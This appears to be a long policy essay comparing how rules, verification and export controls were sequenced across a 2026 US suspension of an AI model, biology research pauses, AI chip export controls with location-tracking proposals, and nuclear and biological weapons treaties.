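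The agencies finished the framework around its deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

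A secret standard fills part of the gap. Participating developers may learn what officials expect, because the order allows agencies to share assessments with them. But the argument against discretion still applies to everyone outside the process, including customers and Congress. The September White House accord contained no published threshold either.

De Mooy accepts that some of the testing has to stay classified. She points out that export rules on encryption long gave exporters a public threshold in bits while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review. She also wants a right of appeal and a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a named legal power. The Federation of American Scientists'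 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since these centres don't depend on money from the developers.

### How each position reads the episode

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a controls-first view, in which officials stop the export and judge the technical merits later. A supporter of this view can call the June letter a success because within three weeks the government had a better classifier, a promise of early access and a draft severity scale. If Sacks is right that Anthropic initially refused to fix the flaw, the company might not have produced any of these as quickly without the order.

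The case for haste is weaker here than it is for chips. Officials who decide not to restrict a hosted model this week can still restrict it next week, because users don't have copies of it. Waiting risks only what users do with the model in the meantime, including any flaws they find and any answers a rival collects for distillation. In the timing test for early controls, the value of preventing irreversible transfers is therefore small, so most of the case has to come from harm averted during the gap. By Anthropic's account, the order averted almost none because attackers could use other models, while by the government's account it may have averted a great deal. The test can't show whether the order was justified without a measure of severity, which was missing.

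People who want standards first see the same letter as a warning. Rozenshtein calls it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts" and wants Congress to set up a framework with a defined process. Anthropic complained that the order fell short of the legal process the company has asked for. House members wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June that the precedent could affect developers, researchers and investors across the AI sector (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

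Waiting for the standard would have left Fable as it was for seven more weeks, until 1 August, and the standard that arrived was secret. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks said, that would have been far too long. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi takes a more workable position, arguing that the White House needs the power to order a model offline in an emergency but that the facts here did not justify using it. This position requires a quick check of the facts after the order, but it doesn't require a complete standard beforehand.

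The last two weeks of the episode look something like linked steps. Anthropic made progress and got Mythos back for some users, then made commitments and got Fable back for everyone, on terms that let the government reverse the deal. But the steps were not agreed in advance. Lutnick could have named the flaw in his first letter, asked CAISI to test a fix, and promised to lift the order when the fix passed. This approach seems to have been feasible, since Anthropic built the classifier and CAISI tested it within 18 days.

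### Three pauses in biology

Scientists themselves asked for the first of the biology pauses. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. They also asked them to put off joining DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Finally, they called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

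The meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, replaced the pause with provisional rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

The US government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or help them spread through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The government's biosecurity advisory board made recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017.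 The Department of Health and Human Services did not adopt its own review framework until December 2017, when NIH lifted the pause.

The third began on 5 May 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new oversight policy was complete. He gave the White House science office 120 days to write one. A policy finished in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May, but Trump had now told officials to revise or replace it. The deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a replacement.

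| Pause | Who imposed it | Scope | Length of gap | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven scientists, by voluntary request | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide | 7 months to provisional rules, 23 months to official guidelines | The Asilomar meeting, then the NIH guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | New federal funding for some work on three groups of viruses | 38 months | A framework for reviewing proposals before funding them |
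| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | President Trump | Federally funded "dangerous" work on any infectious agent or toxin | Planned as 120 days, but longer | No replacement policy by the deadline |

The 1974 letter was the most precise of the three. Berg and his colleagues knew the experiments well enough to name them, so other researchers could tell whether their own work was covered. The 2014 pause was less precise, and NIH had to exempt several projects that adapted the MERS virus to mice to test treatments. The 2025 definition covered far more than three groups of viruses, and NIH asked the scientists it funded to identify which of their own projects might fall under it.

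The first pause ended quickly partly because the people who had stopped work also wrote the provisional rules and wanted to start again. Few laboratories could do the experiments, so a voluntary request was enough to pause them. This arrangement also had drawbacks. The organisers at Asilomar kept to laboratory safety and left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and the NIH guidelines bound only scientists the agency funded. If AI companies wrote the standard that released them from a control, they might also define the problem narrowly.

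In 2014 and 2025, by contrast, officials wrote the policy and scientists had to wait for it. The 2014 pause was to end when the policy was ready, with no deadline, and it continued for 19 months after the advisory board had reported. In 2025 officials had a deadline for the policy, but the suspension did not lapse when they missed it. Such a deadline puts little pressure on the people who have to meet it.

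Lutnick's order set no date for a standard but still ended sooner than any of the three. Both sides were losing something every day it lasted. Anthropic had a product used by hundreds of millions of people and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rozenshtein thinks the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. A small laboratory waiting for a research grant can't put that kind of pressure on a government, and neither could a small AI developer.

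## Chip export controls before verification

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, can't withdraw a chip it sold last year to a data centre in Malaysia. Since October 2022, exporters have been able to look up which chips need a licence for China, but US officials have had few ways to find out where a chip went after the sale or who was using it.

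A control like this can still restrain sellers who fear prosecution, but it is much weaker against a buyer abroad who passes the chips on before anyone visits. Until November 2026, it also did little about a buyer who kept the chips in place and rented them to a Chinese company.

### A clear threshold that kept moving

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two published limits, one for processing performance and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links. The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so both chips then needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below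 the new limits.

The main measure is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The 2023 limit was 4,800. The H20 scores about 2,400, while the H100 and H200 score about 16,000.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First licence requirement for advanced chips | Tighter |
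| October 2023 | New limits catch the chips Nvidia designed around the old ones | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Administration lets H20 sales resume, then asks for a share of the revenue | Looser |
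| December 2025 and January 2026 | Administration opens H200 sales to case-by-case review | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rule restricts remote access and adds licence requirements for more countries | Tighter |

In nine months, the administration went from blocking a chip that scored 2,400 to considering applications for one that scored 16,000. None of the changes in the table required chips to report their location.

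### What leaked

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates have wide ranges. Scher and colleagues' estimate for China runs from 100,000 to a million H100s by late 2025.

Prosecutions give firmer figures but cover only the cases that investigators find. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to an NBC report cited in Sputnik's *美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips. The charges are allegations, and a rise in such cases could mean more smuggling or more investigators.

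Import records are more complete, but they don't show where chips go after the buyer receives them. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At the same assumed price, that is about 115,000 chips. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the company says it complies with US export controls. Its imports don't belong in the smuggling total, because some or all of the chips may still be where Megaspeed said they were.

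Chinese labs can also rent chips that reached other countries lawfully and stayed there. Whether such deals were legal before November 2026 is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's new claims about past deals "significant but contestable". Smuggling estimates exclude this computing power, so they understate how much US technology Chinese labs can use.

### How a chip can show where it is

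A chip can prove that it is close to a known place, because its reply to a message can't travel faster than light. A secure version of the check works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but can't produce it.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
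3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.
5. Operators repeat the test from other servers. Each result puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

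d ≤ vt / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and no signal can travel faster than 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is within 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,500 km however it travelled. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't in China.

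A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and a delay only makes the chip look further away. Forwarding the question from Singapore to a chip in China fails too, because it adds travel time. Copying the secret key onto a machine in Singapore would work, so the key has to be very hard to extract. The method is less useful near a border. A reply sent by fibre would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip is less than 150 km from a server, and ordinary network delays could use up that time.

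Nvidia already has a simpler tool called Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The customer installs a program that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the check is weakest for many of the chips that smugglers have had the most time to move.

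Smugglers are unlikely to install the tracking program, so tracking catches them only if someone has a list of every chip sold and follows up when one does not respond. That chip might be in China, but it might also be broken or in storage, so an inspector has to go and look.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. This matters because the November 2026 rule, according to The Vanguard USA, exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those that choose videos on social media. A Chinese company could rent a large cluster for its recommender and train a frontier model on it at night, and the chips would report the same location throughout. To catch this, inspectors would need customer records and a way to check what the chips were computing. Methods for checking the computation still need research.

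### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to agree to include the act in the final annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

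The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Eastland's sources described the later changes to the bills as minimal. If that deadline survives and the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the department could impose the requirement as late as December 2027. The United States would then have controlled chip exports for more than five years before requiring anyone to track the chips.

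The department would also choose the method. Its options include site inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If officials relied only on company statements, they would have little more than the paperwork they already collect.

Surprise inspections could work well. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 500 have gone to China. An inspector who looks for 50 serial numbers chosen at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. But the audits in the March text are "periodic". Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, objects that owners could prepare for predictable visits by moving evidence off site. They could also keep diverted chips nearby and bring them back for the count.

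The chip industry spent much of 2026 disputing whether chips could be tracked. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

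Three of the firms that call tracking feasible, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology. They wrote to congressional leaders in support of the act and acknowledged that they would benefit from it.

People who want controls first argue that a control in force gives companies a reason to help build verification. The chip controls only weakly support that claim. They had been in force for about three years when Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and the company made it compulsory only after a scandal, days before its chief executive testified to the Senate. The threat of a tracking law probably influenced Nvidia more than the controls did.

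Nvidia's requirement is also modest so far. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. But Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

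### The November crackdown

Unnamed officials cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) said Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and again on 5 November 2026. They said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed it and warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. The Commerce Department denied that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick about the delays. It had added no one to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

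Action came after news reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the spying claim groundless. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November. Four days later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the official notice cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had happened.

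The rule probably matters more than the listing, because it covers remote access and sellers are expected to check on a data centre's customers. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely routes for diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

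At full speed, the roughly 750 H100s that the threshold allows could still perform 10^24 operations in about 16 days and 10^25 in about five months. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese lab might stay below it by renting from several unconnected owners. The rule also restricts rental only indirectly, by controlling the chips. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly, as Kasanmascheff explains.

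The effect of the Megaspeed listing is less clear. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said it would barely affect the company's access to Nvidia chips, because officials left out a designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another US rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing means officials will refuse licences by default. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the US listing.

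### Pax Silica

The United States also wants help from the countries that chips pass through. Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to make technology supply chains more secure, began in December 2025. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners in the group signed its San Francisco Declaration. They promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

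This gives Washington a forum for requesting customs and ownership records, but doesn't yet provide them. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out that the declaration is not binding. In the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories proposed five working groups on subjects from AI adoption to supply chain security, but none specifically on tracking chips.

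The membership is a bigger problem. Of the five countries that the November rule treats as likely diversion routes, only Singapore signed. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have joined a rival AI organisation that China launched in July. The State Department had warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both sides' initiatives, according to a leaked letter described in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kazakhstan belongs to both anyway. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Chinese officials say they oppose closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

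A government that hosts data centres can help inspectors without joining any international agreement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power use gives a rough check on how many chips are running, so these records could be more useful to inspectors than Malaysia's signature on a declaration.

### Did the controls slow China?

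The better-supported claim is that the controls have limited Chinese computing power. Even Chatham House, which thinks the policy will largely fail, accepts that evidence suggests Chinese companies have less computing power because of the controls.

The opposing claim is that shortages pushed China to make its own chips and to get more from each one. Chatham House says the Chinese lab DeepSeek built a strong, cheap model through better memory management and synthetic data, without relying on the most advanced chips. But efficient methods save money even for a lab with plenty of chips, so DeepSeek had reason to use them anyway, and most of the evidence for either claim can also be explained another way.

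| What happened | How controls could explain it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs trail US ones by several months or more | They have fewer and weaker chips | They have less capital |
| Huawei was expected to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 | China can't buy the best chipmaking tools | Its chip industry started far behind |
| China is investing heavily in its own chips | Buyers can't rely on US suppliers | Its big chip programmes began before the controls |
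| Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly | Labs short of chips let other people run their models | The models are cheap |

To identify the effects of the controls, researchers would need to know what Chinese companies would have bought and built without them. The lack of verification makes this harder because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. If smugglers brought in 100,000 H100s, Chinese labs have done remarkably well with little hardware. If they brought in a million, the labs' success is due less to their efficiency and more to poor enforcement of the controls.

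Recent sales figures leave the effect of US chip controls unclear. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, so Chinese buyers also had a legal supply. Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, but this doesn't by itself show that US controls ended those sales, because they required willing Chinese buyers as well as permission from Washington. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Chinese chipmakers were therefore still buying foreign equipment, so their growth is poor evidence of what they could do without it.

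Both claims can be true, because controls can reduce computing power now while giving Chinese companies a reason to build substitutes for later.

### Reversals and missing verification

The Megaspeed case suggests that reversals and delay hurt the controls' credibility more than missing verification did. US authorities had suspected the company since 2024, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to it. Better tracking might have given them proof, but they didn't need it to act. They eventually listed Megaspeed based on the risk of diversion, which they could have cited much earlier. Other companies could see that a well-known suspect remained off the list for more than two years after the investigation began.

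This is only one case, though, and people know about it because of a scandal. Companies that went unnoticed because nobody could check their chips don't appear in the record. The lack of verification may also have contributed to the delay, since an official who wants to avoid a trade dispute can more easily put off a decision when the evidence is uncertain.

The reversals were probably worse for governments and lawful buyers than imperfect enforcement. A data centre operator making a three-year investment could plan around an imperfectly enforced rule if it knew the rule would last, but not around the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington issued and then declined to enforce. Chinese buyers had a similar problem when the H20 and H200 became available. Those who expected the policy to change again had a reason to keep investing in Chinese chips, so the reversals may have encouraged the substitution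 that looser controls were supposed to prevent.

Despite the policy's "fits and starts", Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls since 2022. A company that had ignored each announcement and prepared for gradual tightening would have been roughly right. A long-term trend is more useful to a large company with good lawyers than to a small cloud provider waiting on one shipment.

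Congress could make reversals harder by putting the limits into law. The AI Overwatch Act, also approved for the final defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Buyers could then be more certain of the rule, but the president would find it harder to relax it in exchange for a Chinese concession.

Verification could also improve credibility by giving honest buyers something in return for being checked. Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia for International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new rules add compliance work for customers who have already passed screening. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped those customers get approved. The Commerce Department could now offer faster licences to data centres that accept tracking and surprise inspections. If it collects the data but still makes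 those buyers wait, others will have little reason to volunteer.

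## What nuclear, biological and chemical treaties show about gaps

The United States controlled chip exports for more than four years without a reliable way to track where the chips went. Some weapons treaties have had much longer gaps between setting a rule and being able to check compliance. The convention that bans biological weapons took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectors.

Weapons treaties combine the same parts as AI rules. The ban is an internal standard, inspection is verification, and limits on exporting materials and equipment are external controls. Governments have introduced these parts in several orders since 1945, and defectors and opened archives have revealed some of what happened in the gaps between them.

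### Bombs or inspectors first

In mid-1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about half a dozen. The UN had just set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to keep atomic energy peaceful. On 14 June the US delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of every country's nuclear industry, and inspect and license the rest. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's text of his speech, offers that the United States will stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it has, but only after governments have agreed on this system and put it "into effective operation". Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

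Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of ratifying the ban. Within six months they would pass national laws to punish violations, so each government would enforce the ban on itself. They would wait until the ban was in force to consider how to make sure everyone observed it, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

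Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation, explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) how each order suited its proposer. Under the US plan, the authority's first job was to survey the world's uranium, which would have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up any bombs. The Soviet Union was hiding the location of its military and industrial sites as a defence against atomic attack, so early inspection would have exposed its targets while the United States could still strike them. Gromyko's order put the risk on the United States, which was shrinking its army and relying on the bomb to contain the large Soviet forces in Europe. It would have lost the bomb within months, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

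Either process might also have stopped halfway. If Baruch's had stopped, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where Soviet uranium was. If Gromyko's had stopped, the Soviet Union would have kept its army and its secrets, and the United States would have had to rebuild its arsenal.

Baruch offered to move in stages, but the United States would take each step in reducing its arsenal only after the matching stage of international control was working, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. The other side therefore had to go first at every stage.

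Ten members of the commission voted for the US plan on 30 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. In June 1947 Gromyko came closer to the US position by proposing an international commission whose inspectors would visit mines and nuclear plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But Gromyko still insisted that a ban on atomic weapons take effect before the inspections. In April 1948 the majority rejected his plan. In a statement that Goldschmidt helped to write, they argued that it was "completely unrealistic" to expect a country to give up atomic weapons without assurance about the others. That autumn the Soviet Union offered to let the ban and the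 inspections start together. The majority kept to its own plan, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

A different order would probably not have prevented this failure. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. In 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. Goldschmidt suspects that the Soviet leaders could safely offer inspection in 1947 because they attached a condition the West was sure to refuse.

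A government can therefore use a dispute over sequence to refuse an agreement politely. One way to test for this is to offer to move at the same time, since a country that only fears going first has a reason to accept. The test is imperfect, because the Soviet Union made such an offer less than a year before it detonated its first atomic bomb.

### Banning only what others can detect

The two countries later avoided a gap by banning fewer kinds of tests. In early 1963 they were negotiating an end to all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept,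 rather than results of the science.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. States could detect these tests without entering each other's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out hundreds of them.

Scientists from many countries then spent two decades working out how to monitor underground tests, and diplomats used their designs in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. This is the closest arms control has come to finishing verification first. The monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and this readiness trigger gives each of them a veto. Several, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so the ban is still not in force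 after 30 years.

### A treaty with a deadline for inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban took effect before the detailed inspection rules were written. From 5 March 1970, when the treaty came into force, its members without nuclear weapons were bound not to make or acquire them. They also had to accept nuclear safeguards, but the treaty did not set out how the inspections would work. An IAEA committee spent the next year writing a model agreement, which the agency's board approved in April 1971, 13 months after the ban took effect.

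Article III of the treaty set a timetable for closing the gap. The original members had 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA and another 18 months to bring it into force, so their agreements were due by early March 1972. A country that joined later had to start negotiating when it joined and had the same 18 months to finish. The treaty set no penalty for missing the deadline, and many countries missed it. A handful of small states with little or no nuclear activity still had no agreement in force in the 2020s.

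*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that so many countries agreed to nuclear inspections because inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, as nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept apart from everything else. In 1967, West Germany complained that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on the West German nuclear industry, but it raised no fears about its other military secrets. It also saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that it was not building a bomb.

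North Korea's case shows that the deadline did little to stop a government that wanted to delay. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. Its inspection agreement was due in June 1987, but the IAEA had sent it the wrong form, so it got another 18 months. It missed that deadline too, because it wanted US nuclear weapons out of South Korea first. President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that he would withdraw such weapons from bases abroad, and North Korea's agreement came into force in April 1992, nearly five years after the original deadline.

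North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years when inspections began. North Korea told the inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but their samples suggested it had done so several times. The inspectors could watch the reactor from then on, but they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made before they arrived. The dispute over that history led to the crisis that the Agreed Framework of 1994 temporarily settled. AI inspectors would have the same trouble establishing which chips a company had bought, or which models it had trained, before inspections began.

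The Soviet bargain also shows how a reward can secure the wrong step. Moscow tied its reactors to North Korea signing the treaty, when it could have tied them to the start of inspections.

### Lists that followed a test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also contained an external control. Members could not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless nuclear safeguards covered the material. But the treaty did not list the equipment. A group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, began work on a list in 1971 and published it in September 1974.

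India, which had not joined the treaty, had exploded a nuclear device that May, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The explosion led the main exporters to begin meeting in London in 1975. They included France, which was also outside the treaty. This second group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published stricter guidelines in 1978.

An earlier list would not have stopped India, because the reactor had been running since 1960. The exporters' new rules applied to later sales. The Zangger list would have appeared even without the explosion, because the committee had already been working for three years. But the explosion did lead to the wider group and the stricter guidelines.

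### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, had an inspection agreement and let inspectors in regularly. They checked the nuclear material Iraq declared. At Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, they visited some buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in others.

Inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers. That June they photographed trucks speeding away from a military base with huge magnets from the machines Iraq had built to enrich uranium. Iraq had built some of this equipment from ordinary industrial goods that no nuclear export list covered.

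The IAEA arguably had the legal right to look beyond states' declarations before the war. The model agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material that a state failed to declare, and it allowed special inspections. In practice the agency had settled into checking declarations, and member states had not encouraged it to do more.

Governments then closed two gaps. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control exports of industrial goods with nuclear uses. In 1997, 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit places at 24 hours' notice and can sample surfaces, soil and air for traces of undeclared work.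 The protocol is voluntary, and some countries with substantial nuclear programmes, such as Brazil, have not accepted it.

Ordinary committee work produced the model agreement and the first export list, but the stricter supplier rules, the controls on industrial goods and the Additional Protocol each followed a failure. Governments had known about some of the weaknesses, but inspections cost money and annoy industry, and few governments wanted more of them before anyone had been caught.

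Bringing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty into force in 1970 still seems to have been better than waiting for stronger inspections. A treaty that required the inspection system of 1997 would probably have attracted few members, since much of the case for that system came later, from Iraq's secret nuclear program. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine have them. Alliances and cost explain part of the difference, so nobody can say how much of it is due to the treaty.

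### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, and they had nine months to destroy any they already held. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The convention provides for no inspections, and unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it names no inspector and sets no deadline for agreeing on one.

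Giving up biological weapons was an easy promise for the United States to make. President Nixon had already renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable. Many officials also thought that nobody could verify a ban, since the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons, but they preferred an unverified ban to none.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of violating the convention but had no right to send inspectors. Western governments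 learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia allowed some visits to civilian sites over the next few years but never opened its military laboratories.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, let inspectors visit some of them, and allowed investigations of suspected cheating. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose business secrets and biodefence research. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate. Daley notes that members had also quarrelled over export controls.

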